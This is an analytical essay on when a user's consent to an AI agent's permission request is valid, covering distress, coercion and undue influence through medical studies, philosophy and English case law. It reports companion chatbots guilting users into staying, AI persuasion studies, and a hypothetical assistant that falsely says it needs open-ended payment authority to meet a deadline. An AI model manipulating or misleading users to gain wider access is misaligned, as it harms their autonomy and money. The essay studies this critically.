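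Some researchers suspect that the standard interview for assessing capacity to consent misses some effects of distress. Its test of appreciation grew out of court cases about antipsychotic drugs, where the typical patient had delusions or denied being ill. A depressed patient can acknowledge the illness, repeat the facts correctly and still be unable to imagine getting better. In one study, 40 severely depressed patients referred for electroconvulsive therapy scored well on the interview, but doctors in another study judged that 22% of patients referred for the same treatment could not consent. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that a distressed person can consent than it seems.

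### Frightened people without a diagnosis

Most people who receive an eviction notice are not mentally ill. There is much less evidence about ordinary fear than about mental illness, and the best of it comes from patients who were having a heart attack when doctors invited them to join a clinical trial.

Williams, French and White (2003), in *Informed consent during the clinical emergency of acute myocardial infarction*, studied 399 heart attack patients in 16 hospitals in New Zealand and Australia. Only 18% read the information sheet before deciding. The researchers assessed the competence of 145 patients. They placed 52% in the lowest grade and judged 18% not competent to consent.

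These results are alarming, but fear may not be the main cause. The patients were in pain, and some had taken morphine. The sheet also required the reading level of an 18-year-old finishing school, and only 22% of the patients had studied beyond secondary school, so many of them might have struggled with it even when calm and free of pain.

In a much smaller study, *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* (2023), Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues questioned 18 heart-attack patients within three days of their joining a trial. The patients rated their stress during the consent process at 7 out of 10 on average. Most knew what consent was for and that they could withdraw, with average scores above 80 out of 100 on both. But they scored only 33 on alternative treatments, even though the researchers awarded 50 points for answering "do not know". Eighteen patients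 are too few to establish a general rule, but if the same pattern held for permission requests, a user who knows that she is agreeing and can stop later may not realise that a much smaller permission would have been enough.

Other research gives reasons not to treat fear as incapacity. Appelbaum and Grisso (1997), in *Capacities of hospitalized, medically ill patients to consent to treatment*, compared 82 people hospitalized with heart disease to 82 healthy people of the same age, sex, race, education and occupation. The two groups did equally well on three tests of decision-making, and the patients' mental state did not predict their scores. The most likely reason these results differ from those of Williams and colleagues is that a patient admitted for tests, even one with a dangerous illness, usually has more time to think than someone in the middle of a heart attack.

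Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, come closest to testing the effect of distress itself. They gave the MacArthur interview to 56 patients who had just agreed to treatment but not yet started it. About half of those who completed a questionnaire had clinically relevant anxiety. The average score for understanding was only 3.3 out of 6, but neither anxiety nor depression was associated with lower scores on the interview. Anxious patients did report more conflict about the decision, such as feeling uncertain, uninformed or unsupported. Hardly any of the patients mentioned that they could choose care aimed only at relieving symptoms, and the heart patients had also left out an alternative.

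This is weak evidence against the assumption that upset people can't think. The sample was small, and the most distressed patients may have declined to take part. The study could easily have missed a modest effect of anxiety. If Hindmarch and colleagues are right about the interview, the study may also have missed the kind of effect that strong emotion has.

Most people in an emergency also want to be asked. Olsson, Ring and colleagues (2020), in *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, telephoned 414 heart-attack patients a week after they had joined a Swedish trial. The most urgent cases had agreed aloud first and signed later. Of the 414, 94% remembered the request, 68% said they wanted to be consulted before being included, and only 5% would have preferred to find out afterwards. But the researchers did not test whether the patients had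 understood the request. Henriksson, Olsson and colleagues (2024), in *Patients’ experiences of clinical trial participation*, interviewed 21 people from another heart-attack trial. One of them, a 44-year-old woman, said, "Didn't know what I really signed".

In *Emergency Consent*, 26% of 92 people who had joined heart-attack trials would have preferred not to be asked for consent. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* reports that some patients thought it immoral to ask a severely ill person for consent, while others felt that being asked preserved their dignity. An AI agent that stopped asking anyone who seemed upset to make decisions would please people who don't want to be asked, but it would insult those who value being asked.

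English judges have recognised that emotion can prevent a person from deciding. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, analysed 131 judgments and sorted the judges' and experts' explanations into nine kinds. One kind covers people who cannot give weight to relevant facts, sometimes because fear or another emotion overwhelms them. Another covers people who act on impulse without thinking a decision through. In one case, an expert said that a woman asked to weigh up her treatment "simply becomes both distressed and disengaged". The judgments extended beyond medicine, and 26 concerned property and financial affairs.

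But these explanations were uncommon. Of 1,416 passages about capacity, 60 concerned an inability to value or care about relevant facts and 24 concerned impulsiveness. Most of the people in the cases had dementia, an intellectual disability or a psychotic illness, and only four judgments named no impairment. Courts have little experience with healthy adults who are temporarily distressed. The medical studies don't fill this gap either, because they all concern patients deciding about treatment or research. Their results justify some extra care with a frightened user, especially over alternatives, but they don't show that most frightened people have lost the ability to decide.

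### Should a graver decision need firmer capacity?

Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses an amputation because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. She also seems depressed and increasingly confused. Because the refusal may kill her, Appelbaum would expect her to do relatively well on the four abilities before he accepted it, an examination that a patient deciding whether to take a mild painkiller would not face.

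Bioethicists call this approach the sliding scale. James Drane proposed a version in the 1980s with three steps. For a safe treatment that plainly helps, the patient need only be aware of the situation and accept the treatment. If the benefits are uncertain or there are serious alternatives, the patient must understand the options. If the choice looks dangerous and unreasonable to others, such as refusing a life-saving operation, the patient must fully appreciate the decision and give reasons for it. In *Deciding for Others*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock similarly argued that the standard for capacity should rise with the risk, because it balances respect for people's choices against protection of their welfare. According to Appelbaum, a US presidential commission endorsed the approach, and many experts believe that it reflects what courts do.

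Critics object that the scale lets assessors overrule choices they dislike. A doctor who thinks a refusal is disastrous sets a strict standard, the patient fails to meet it, and the doctor's preference prevails. The reasoning test is supposed to assess how the patient decided, regardless of the outcome, but the doctor considers the outcome when deciding how strict to be.

A related complaint is that, under the scale, the same patient could have capacity to accept an operation but not to refuse it. This seems incoherent because accepting and refusing are answers to the same question. If she can weigh the operation against doing nothing, she can presumably do so whichever answer she reaches.

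The best reply is that the scale should determine how sure we need to be that a person has the required ability, while the ability required stays the same. A bank may glance at the signature on a £20 cheque and telephone the customer about a £20,000 one. The standard for a valid signature is the same for both, but the bank checks the larger cheque more carefully because a mistake would cost more. Similarly, a doctor who accepts a patient's consent to a safe treatment has less reason to check her ability than that of a patient who refuses, but has not found her more capable. This removes the paradox, but it remains unfair to question people more closely when they disagree with their doctors.

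When an AI agent asks for broader authority, the risky answer is usually yes, since Dana can reverse a refusal tomorrow but may not be able to reverse what the agent does after a yes. In medicine, Tuffrey-Wijne, Curfs and colleagues (2018), in *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, examined nine Dutch euthanasia cases involving people with intellectual disabilities or autism and concluded that the capacity tests were not strict enough. In one case a psychiatrist thought that the patient lacked capacity, but two other doctors disagreed and the euthanasia went ahead. A spending permission is trivial by comparison, but there too a yes should be checked more carefully than a no because it is harder to undo.

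The means of protection also differ. A company that declines to accept a user's consent withholds a service, which is a much smaller intrusion than a doctor operating on someone who has refused. So the unequal treatment seems easier to defend for software permissions than for surgery.

It is still an intrusion, because Dana would have asked for help and learned that her assistant thought she was too upset to have it. A refusal also doesn't always leave things as they are. If Dana could answer the landlord by 9 a.m. only by letting the assistant send the reply, a no could harm her more than a yes. The same is true for someone with a disability who cannot use the bank's own app and relies on an agent to pay the rent. When both answers carry serious risks, the sliding scale gives no reason to be more suspicious of a yes than of a no.

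The critics' worry about biased assessors also applies to companies judging how much capacity Dana needs, but the bias takes a different form. In a hospital, the danger is usually that a doctor will dismiss a refusal. A company that benefits from broader permissions has a motive to accept every yes, whatever state the user is in, while a company afraid of lawsuits might turn away anyone who mentions being sad.

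### Dana alone at 1 a.m.

In version (a) of the case, Dana's only vulnerability is her distress. Suppose that her assistant could not yet read her email and asked for one hour's access to the thread with her landlord. The table compares that request with the one for standing payment authority.

| | One email thread for one hour | Up to £1,500 a month with no end date |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The assistant can read these messages until 2 a.m. | It can pay anyone, for any purpose, up to the cap each month until she stops it |
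| Appreciation | It will see what she wrote to her landlord | A mistaken payment could take her own rent money months from now |
| Reasoning | Is a better reply worth showing it the thread? | Is this better than approving each payment, setting a lower cap or waiting? |
| Expressing a choice | She says yes | She says yes, and still wants it when she is calmer |

Dana can almost certainly decide about the thread. She has only one fact to understand, the consequences are immediate, and if she misjudges them, the assistant will have read a single conversation. The presumption of capacity should be enough. Questioning her further would delay the help she wants and protect her very little.

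Deciding on the payment authority is harder for her. She can probably repeat the monthly limit, but if the studies of frightened patients are any guide, she may miss that she could approve payments one at a time instead. Her appreciation is doubtful too. If she is certain that she will be homeless by the weekend, an overdraft next spring may not seem real enough to weigh. One way to check is to tell her about the court order and see whether her view of the week ahead changes. If it does, she is frightened but still responding to evidence.

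Dana may still have capacity to grant the payment authority, but one tap at 1 a.m. is poor evidence of it, and on the sliding scale a permission this large calls for better evidence. Appelbaum recommends that doctors, where possible, assess a patient at two different times before concluding that the patient cannot decide. Fear that interferes with thinking may also ease when someone the patient trusts joins the conversation. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* list a comfortable environment among the practicable steps for helping someone decide, and NICE, which issues guidance on health and social care in England, includes reducing a person's distress among the ways to support a decision. Dana can ring friends in the morning, and the reply to her landlord doesn't depend on the payment authority, so waiting a few hours to decide about it would do her little harm.

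Suppose she talks to a friend at 10 a.m., explains what the assistant could do with her money, considers approving each payment herself, and still decides against it. Her capacity is then no longer in serious doubt, even if the friend thinks letting the assistant pay without her approval is a terrible idea.

She might also fail to explain the request at 10 a.m. because it is so loosely worded. In that case, her fear was not the main obstacle, and the assistant would need to ask for something she could understand.

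## When does pressure make a yes invalid?

Valid consent requires voluntariness as well as capacity. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber may understand the choice and decide sensibly, but the robber still has no right to the wallet. Likewise, a user with full capacity can give an agent permission that doesn't justify its actions, if pressure made the permission involuntary.

Pressure alone doesn't make a choice involuntary. People sign a new lease because the old one is running out, and see a dentist because a tooth hurts. It is hard to tell this ordinary pressure from the kind that does make a choice involuntary, and the distinction depends partly on whether the pressure comes from circumstances, from other people or from the party asking for consent.

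### Persuasion, manipulation, threats and offers

*Persuasion* means giving people reasons and letting them judge. "If I can send replies, you won't have to check your email at work" is persuasion, provided it is true. *Manipulation* means getting around a person's judgement by misleading them or exploiting a bias or emotion, as in "I thought you trusted me". *Coercion* means getting agreement by a threat. *Undue inducement* is an offer so attractive that it distorts how the person judges the risks. A free year of service in return for a bank password might be an example.

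*Voluntary in quotation marks*, an interview study of pressure in mental healthcare, describes a similar list by the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum, who separated persuasion, interpersonal leverage, inducements and threats. Interpersonal leverage means making one's warmth conditional on the answer. A relative can do this, and so could an assistant that had been friendly for months and turned curt when its user declined a request.

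An offer can be hard to refuse without being an undue inducement. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, imagines offering £1 million for the sofa of someone who badly needs money for a mortgage. The owner can hardly say no, but the sale is valid. An inducement becomes undue when it stops a person from attending to what they might lose. If a user offered a free year can still explain what could go wrong with their bank account, the offer probably hasn't had this effect, so the questions that test understanding and appreciation will catch most cases of undue inducement.

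### Worse off than what?

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces the modern debate to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked what "worse off" should be measured against. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

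In Alan Wertheimer's later theory, a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the victim is entitled to give in to it. A threat to trample your flowers does not entitle you to kill someone, but a threat to cut off your arm may entitle you to damage a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also accepted that different disputes call for different baselines.

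Some philosophers define coercion without reference to morality. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the suspect, even if the threat is legitimate. But Kiener reports that defenders of this view often admit they need some value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent. The useful question then is whether refusing would leave the person worse off than they are entitled to be. The harm must also be serious enough. A threat to break someone's window is wrong, but it may not invalidate their consent to an operation, since they could refuse and claim the cost of the glass.

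*When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* discusses offering offenders a shorter prison term if they accept methadone treatment. Although this looks coercive, it is clearly an offer, not a threat, when judged against the moral baseline, because a prisoner who refuses only serves a sentence that a court has lawfully imposed. William Green, writing about a similar offer to sex offenders, claims instead that losing one's liberty is so great a deprivation that a prisoner cannot choose freely.

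In Joel Feinberg's best-known example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. She has no claim on his money, so refusing leaves her no worse off than she is entitled to be. Feinberg still calls the offer coercive because she has no tolerable way to decline. The baseline test identifies threats well but misses some ways of exploiting desperation.

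### Deadlines and withheld help

Suppose an assistant says, "Applications close at noon, and I need your permission to submit yours." If both parts are true, this is a warning rather than a threat. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, which applies the theory of coercion to insurers who want their clients' data, argues that a speaker makes a threat only if they intend the consequence to make an option less attractive. A teacher who must grade by a fixed formula does not threaten students by telling them they will do badly unless they study. Likewise, the assistant's maker did not set the noon deadline, and a user who refuses is left where they would have been without the request.

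A company can also set its own deadline so that users lose something by waiting. The warning "Grant access in the next ten minutes or this feature disappears" may be true, but only because the company chose to remove the feature. Whether this is coercion depends on whether the user was entitled to more time, and they may not be if the feature is an optional extra.

A *false* deadline invalidates consent for a different reason. It makes refusing look worse than it is, so the person bases their decision on a situation they aren't in. This is true even if the model misread the date and didn't lie.

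Withholding help until the user grants access is harder to classify. An assistant cannot pay a bill without some means of payment, so asking for one is a condition of the service. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* points out that essentially all voluntary agreements come with conditions, and argues that a desperate patient with no other source of care can still voluntarily accept those of a medical trial. But suppose an assistant has drafted a user's letters for months and now says it will draft the next one only if they link a bank account. Drafting doesn't require a bank account. If the user's subscription covers drafting, the assistant is threatening to withhold something they are entitled to.

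This conclusion would still hold if a company withheld drafts from everyone who hadn't linked an account. Users would come to expect less, so each request would start to look like an offer, as the slave owner's does, but what subscribers had paid for would stay the same. David Zimmerman argues, in a view Kiener also describes, that even a genuine offer coerces when the person making it keeps the other from something better. An employer does this by offering badly paid work while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. A company would be in much the same position if it made switching to a rival assistant impractical, then offered urgent help in return for wider access.

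### When circumstances leave no good alternative

Almost all theorists think that only people can coerce, so a flood or an unpaid bill cannot. Yet someone with no decent alternative hardly seems free. Bioethicists have debated this in the case of trials that prescribe heroin at no charge to people addicted to it.

Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, think that the debate over whether addicted people can consent to receive heroin wrongly focuses on their ability to resist it. One side claims that they cannot refuse heroin and so cannot consent to receive it. The other replies that many stop using when they fear arrest or worry about their children, which proves that they can refuse. Henden and Bærøe instead use a definition from political philosophy, on which a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it *because* they have no other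 acceptable option. An option is acceptable if it keeps the person's well-being above some threshold. Someone who likes an option enough to choose it for its own sake chooses voluntarily, even if all the others are dreadful.

Henden and Bærøe then consider the patients' options. The trials are for people whom other treatments have repeatedly failed. Many can no longer bear the life that comes with buying heroin on the street. After several attempts to quit, they may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that they can't. That leaves the trial, which does not seem very attractive in itself, since only a third of those given the choice in Switzerland took part. Some may therefore enrol only because nothing else seems bearable. Henden and Bærøe conclude that clinicians should consider each person's circumstances, without presuming that consent is voluntary or that it can't be. They admit that their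 reasoning is hypothetical, because they have no evidence of how these patients decide.

The definition seems too strict as a test of valid consent. A patient who dreads surgery and accepts it only because she would otherwise die has no acceptable alternative, but the surgeon does not wrong her by operating. Henden and Bærøe themselves don't think doubts about voluntariness must rule out treatment. When the risks are small and the benefits outweigh them, they suggest relaxing the usual standards of consent or asking a surrogate to protect the patient's interests. It seems better to treat consent given in hard circumstances as valid as long as the party asking did not create those circumstances and does not exploit them.

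Their point about beliefs also applies well to permission requests. People can feel trapped because they are mistaken about their options, and an agent can correct that mistake in a sentence. If a user thinks she must grant open-ended spending authority or lose her home, the agent should tell her that she can approve a single payment instead. An agent that knows this but accepts her yes without telling her is exploiting her mistake.

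### Pressure from family and carers

English judges have had to decide when a relative's influence invalidates a capable adult's decision. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, describes the leading medical case, *Re T*. A pregnant woman, T, refused blood transfusions immediately after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. T herself had renounced that faith. Her child was stillborn, her condition worsened and she lost consciousness. The first judge held that the mother had not destroyed T's will, but the Court of Appeal found ample evidence of undue influence. T's refusal was invalid because it was not really her own decision, although a patient's refusal usually stands even when it is mistaken.

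Lord Donaldson, the lead judge, accepted that relatives may persuade a patient as strongly as they like, as long as the patient still decides independently. The question is whether she means what she says or is "merely saying it for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. He listed three things to look for: a will weakened by exhaustion, pain or depression; a close relationship, such as that of parent and child; and an especially forceful kind of argument, such as a religious one. The same idea, that a person may be "led but not driven", appears in an older case about wills, *Hall v Hall*.

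The test does not require bad intentions, and T's mother was presumably sincere. Courts also apply it more readily in some contexts than in others. In the case of *Mrs U*, a fertility clinic asked a man to withdraw his consent for his wife to use his sperm after his death. He did so and died soon afterwards. The Court of Appeal refused to find undue influence, largely because consent is so important in the law on fertility treatment. Courts sometimes presume undue influence in relationships of trust, but here Mrs U had to prove it.

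The court decided *Re T* under the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a power that does not come from statute. Judges still use it for adults who have capacity under the Mental Capacity Act but are under someone else's control. According to Lewis (2021), in *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy?*, its purpose is to allow the person "unencumbered decision making" by removing the pressure.

Judges have gone further than that. Ariyo, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity*, describe the case of Mr Meyers, a blind man of 97 who wanted to live with his son. The local authority alleged that the son neglected him. It had tried for two years to improve his care, with little success, and he had become so malnourished that his life was at risk. The judge accepted that Mr Meyers had capacity and saw no evidence that the son had forced him, but held that the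 intensity of their relationship prevented a truly informed decision. The judge allowed Mr Meyers to go home but barred his son from living there. Lewis objects that courts treat vulnerability as the opposite of autonomy. Someone under pressure may still reason soundly from their own values, and a court may overlook this if it asks only whether the pressure impaired their consent.

Ariyo and colleagues screened 152 judgments and found 20 in which a named person's influence bore on someone's capacity. The 20 judgments contained 54 relevant statements, most of which fell into five types.

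| How the influence caused a problem | Statements | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The person could not keep an independent view or free will | 15 | 8 |
| It narrowed the person's view of the options | 12 | 7 |
| The person valued or depended on the relationship | 12 | 9 |
| The person was suggestible in general | 6 | 5 |
| The person denied facts about the influencer or the relationship | 6 | 3 |

In one case, a 94-year-old woman, G, feared she would have to go into a care home, and the local authority suspected her carers of exaggerating the danger to keep her dependent on them. The judge described her as "at times almost paralysed" by the threats. In a very different case, KR gave great weight to his wife's wishes about where he should live, and said this was normal between husband and wife. The judge agreed and did not intervene.

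The line between these extremes is unclear. In one case, a psychiatrist successfully argued that a woman's overwhelming loyalty to two relatives had distorted her decisions, which is similar to what KR said about his wife. Half of the 20 cases involved an intellectual disability and only two involved no reported current impairment, so the judgments are a limited guide to healthy adults with insistent relatives.

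Craigie proposes a sharper test, intended for people who help adults with mental disabilities make decisions. Support becomes undue influence when it adds considerations that aren't part of the options, such as threats, incentives or emotional leverage, or when it shuts down discussion of the options. Under this test, an agent could say "It could pay the wrong person", because that is a risk of the permission, but not "I'll be hurt if you say no". The test is stricter than the older cases, which allow appeals to affection and gratitude, but it has the advantage that an outsider can apply it to the words alone.

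### Pressure from the AI system

Some direct evidence of emotional pressure by AI comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six of these apps. Five of them responded manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, for example with guilt, pleading or a hint of something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

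The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Participants who received a polite farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. Those who read that the chatbot wanted "to say one more thing" sent 3.60 and stayed another 98 seconds. Needy and controlling replies had smaller effects but still kept people longer than the polite farewell. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

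The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants answered politely, some even reassuring the chatbot. These participants resemble Lord Donaldson's patient who agrees for a quiet life, although they gave up only a minute or so.

Current models can also talk people into bigger commitments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system competed with professional canvassers to raise money for charity, and got participants to give 14.7p more of a £1 bonus. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Across the models and strategies tested, larger effects on people's opinions did not predict larger effects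 on signing. *Hall v Hall* describes undue influence as pressure that overpowers the will without convincing the judgement, and this result suggests that an AI system's success in getting people to act is a poor measure of how far it has convinced them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that models explicitly instructed to manipulate people had a clear effect on what those people did with money in conversations about finance. The effect was not statistically clear in conversations about public policy or health.

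These experiments measured time spent chatting, opinions, signatures, donations and investments, but not whether people gave an agent more authority. Two other studies did measure permission decisions, but neither set out to put users under emotional pressure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions, and varied only which actions ran automatically, needed approval or were blocked. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* included unnecessary data in 5 of its 20 permission questions and warned participants that this might happen.

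The pressure that keeps people chatting might also persuade them to give an agent access to their bank accounts, though this is an inference. People may guard their savings more carefully than a £1 bonus. But granting access takes one tap and costs nothing at the time, so it should be easier to obtain than a donation.

### Nudges and fair opportunity

Patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90% chance of success than when told it has a 10% chance of failure. Influences like this, which work through mental shortcuts, are called nudges. Every approval card contains some, if only because one button has to come first. If all nudges invalidated consent, nobody could validly consent to anything on a screen.

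Kiener argues that a nudge invalidates consent only when it is illegitimate control, which means pressure that wrongs the person by depriving them of a fair opportunity to decide. In one of his two test cases, Betty has cancer but ignores the evidence because racial prejudice makes her distrust her doctor. The medical team sends a nurse whom she will believe for equally bad reasons, and he tells her only to take the evidence seriously. She does, and agrees to surgery because of what she learns. Her consent is valid because the decision was still hers, even though the team concealed the nudge and exploited a bias.

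In the other case, Alan publicly urges people to volunteer for medical research but hates medical procedures. A researcher with a grudge surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what is happening and knows how to dodge questions, but he is tired and says yes. Kiener considers this consent invalid because the researcher set a trap for his own purposes and made Alan decide worse than he would have if left alone.

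Kiener counts exploiting someone's tiredness, anxiety or agitation as illegitimate control. A company that timed its requests for moments when users were upset would therefore get invalid consent, even if every request was accurate and easy to decline. A request that arrives at 1 a.m. because the user is working on the problem then is not exploitative, but it comes close if the assistant can tell that she is exhausted and asks for more authority than the task needs. Encouraging her to decide the next day is also a nudge, but it improves her decision.

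Whether pressure invalidates consent depends largely on what counts as illegitimate pressure. Kiener derives his standard from the duties that doctors and researchers owe to patients, and concedes that consent obtained by the same methods might be voluntary in some settings outside medicine. Software companies have no settled code of such duties. An agent that asks to write and pay in someone's name is more like a solicitor than a shop, though anyone who thinks of it as a shop will tolerate tricks they would not accept from a solicitor.

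Perhaps users could agree beforehand to being influenced. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) defends a version of this for patients near the end of life. The doctor asks whether the patient wants only information, or a fuller discussion in which the doctor may recommend a treatment and challenge the patient's reasoning. If the patient validly chooses the fuller discussion, influence that would otherwise be undue is no longer undue, much as consent to surgery covers each incision. The doctor must offer the choice neutrally, explain how the influence works, disclose conflicts of interest, make clear that neither answer brings a penalty or reward, and let the patient switch at any time.

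One objection is that patients might choose guidance only because they defer to doctors. Abernethy replies that disclosure and neutrality make this less likely. He adds that deference doesn't normally invalidate consent, because many people accept an operation largely on a doctor's word and the surgeon does not wrong them by performing it.

This justifies some of what an assistant might do, such as sending blunt reminders about overdue bills to a user who asked for them in a calm week. But Abernethy requires the doctor to be trying to serve the patient's values, and a company that presses for broader access usually has a stake in the answer. A user who agreed to be pushed about bills also hasn't agreed to be pushed into giving the assistant more power. The user also has to agree before the crisis, since Abernethy requires the patient to be emotionally prepared for the choice.

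### Dana, her brother and the 9 a.m. deadline

In version (c) of the case, Dana's landlord, brother and assistant all pressure her, and her yes could be valid despite some of that pressure but not the rest.

The landlord's deadline is part of her circumstances. If he is entitled to ask for an answer by 9 a.m., the deadline does not invalidate what she agrees to in order to meet it. If he had threatened to change the locks at 9 a.m. without a court order, that would be coercion, because the lockout would leave her worse off than she is entitled to be. Either deadline gives her a reason to send a reply, but not to hand over £1,500 a month indefinitely.

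Her brother's urging is probably harmless. He may say that she is exhausted and that the assistant would take over the bills, which is an argument about the permission and ordinary family advice. It would be different if he said that he was sick of helping her and would stop answering her calls. Two of Lord Donaldson's three warning signs, exhaustion and a close relationship, are present in any case, so asking her again when he is out of the room would be sensible. His pressure could invalidate her yes even though the permission is not for him. T's mother was not treating T either, and the hospital still could not rely on T's refusal. Likewise, the assistant's maker could do nothing wrong and still receive a yes that reflects the brother's will rather than hers.

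The most serious problem is the assistant's own wording. The assistant tells Dana that it cannot meet the deadline unless she agrees to the whole request. This is hard to believe, because it already drafts replies for her to send. It could write the letter now, and she could send it before going to bed. If so, the assistant has told her something false about the thing she fears, and a yes based on that claim is invalid even if her brother said nothing.

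The claim could be true if the company had removed every smaller option, so that Dana had to grant everything or go without a letter. But then she would lose the drafting she already has if she refused to let the agent spend money, which it doesn't need to do to write the letter. If her subscription entitles her to that drafting, the company is using the product's design to threaten her.

Dana might also have wanted for weeks to let the assistant handle her payments, and ignored what it said about the deadline. Most theorists think that a threat coerces only if it is the reason the person gives in. A robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity has not been coerced. Similarly, a false statement that Dana ignored would not have produced her consent. But the assistant can't tell from her tap on the button why she agreed, so it can't assume she ignored the statement.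 It can correct what it said and ask only for permission to send tonight's reply. Her yes to that would be valid unless her brother had pushed her into it, and the payments can wait until he has gone home.

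## Does relying on the assistant make its request suspect?

In version (b) of Dana's case, nobody urges her to agree and the assistant makes no false claim about a deadline. Dana has relied on it every day for eight months and has few people to turn to. Someone who feels unable to manage without an assistant may agree to whatever it proposes, but a test that looks for threats, tricks or emotional leverage would find nothing wrong with Dana's consent.

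English courts have long dealt with a similar problem between people. When someone who relies heavily on another person agrees to something surprising, a court may presume undue influence without direct proof of pressure. The stronger party then has to show that the other person agreed freely.

### How courts presume undue influence

*Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) describes the 1887 case behind much of the modern rule. Miss Allcard was 26 when her priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood in London. She joined, took a vow of poverty, promised obedience and gave the Mother Superior almost everything she owned. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to recover gifts worth £10,171, or more than £1.3 million in 2020 money.

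The first judge ruled against Allcard because she had acted deliberately and had discussed her plans with her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal found that she had chosen the religious life freely, that nobody had pressured her, and that the Mother Superior had not used the gifts for personal gain. But the sisterhood's rules barred Allcard from seeking outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent, and the court held that the Mother Superior had not rebutted the presumption of undue influence. Allcard still lost because she had waited six years after leaving the sisterhood to ask for the property back.

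The leading modern judgment is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001). It concerned eight wives who had put up their homes as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. In the main opinion, Lord Nicholls explained how the presumption works.

The person challenging the transaction must first show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over her. In some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law assumes that one party has influence over the other, and the stronger party cannot dispute it. The law does not assume this between spouses, or normally between banker and customer, though a banker can come to dominate a particular customer.

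She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation. One judge in *Allcard* gave the example of a gift too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls kept this requirement because, without it, courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent.

If she shows both, the burden of producing evidence shifts to the other party. In an 1881 case, a father had persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their inheritance to pay his mortgage debts. He never appeared in court to explain himself, so the children won.

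The stronger party can rebut the presumption by showing that the weaker party acted of her own free will, and the worse the transaction is for her, the better the explanation must be. Independent advice is the usual evidence, but it may not be enough, because a person can fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone else's influence.

Judges have differed on whether undue influence requires misconduct. Lord Nicholls said that it means someone has misused their influence. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Cotton said that the court could step in on grounds of public policy without finding that the recipient had done anything wrong, and Sir Martin Nourse quoted him in a later Court of Appeal judgment to correct "continuing misconceptions". Allen describes an Australian case in which a Hare Krishna follower gave her $87,000 home to the founders of a community, who had told her that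 the gift was too large. The judge still found undue influence. If Cotton was right, a company could behave decently, warn its user and still be unable to rely on her consent.

The case closest to Dana's involved a woman, M, who needed more and more help with her finances from another woman, S. According to Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013), the judge found no evidence that S had coerced M. But because M depended on S and several of M's transactions called for an explanation, S had to rebut the presumption. S had gained her influence by being useful, as an assistant does. Law Journals' *Hart & anr v Burbidge & ors* (2013) adds that independent advice was one way to rebut the presumption, but was neither essential nor always sufficient.

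These cases concern gifts and contracts, so they apply to an app permission only by analogy. The analogy is most useful for deciding who should have to prove what. A dependent person will struggle to prove why she agreed, while the other party often knows more about how the agreement came about.

### Patients recruited by their own doctor

A patient whose doctor invites them to join the doctor's own study may worry that refusing will disappoint the doctor or affect their care. *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* (Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden, 2014) reviews eight sets of research guidelines that address this problem. Some have someone other than the doctor seek consent. The 2013 Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, requires that person to be "completely independent" of the relationship. Other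 guidelines require the doctor to tell the patient certain things, such as that refusing will not affect their treatment.

Neither safeguard works as well as it sounds. Research nurses often ask for consent in the doctor's place, but they may have recruitment targets, and sometimes their jobs depend on meeting those targets. Many also care for the patients they recruit, who can come to depend on them too. The doctor usually learns the patient's answer anyway.

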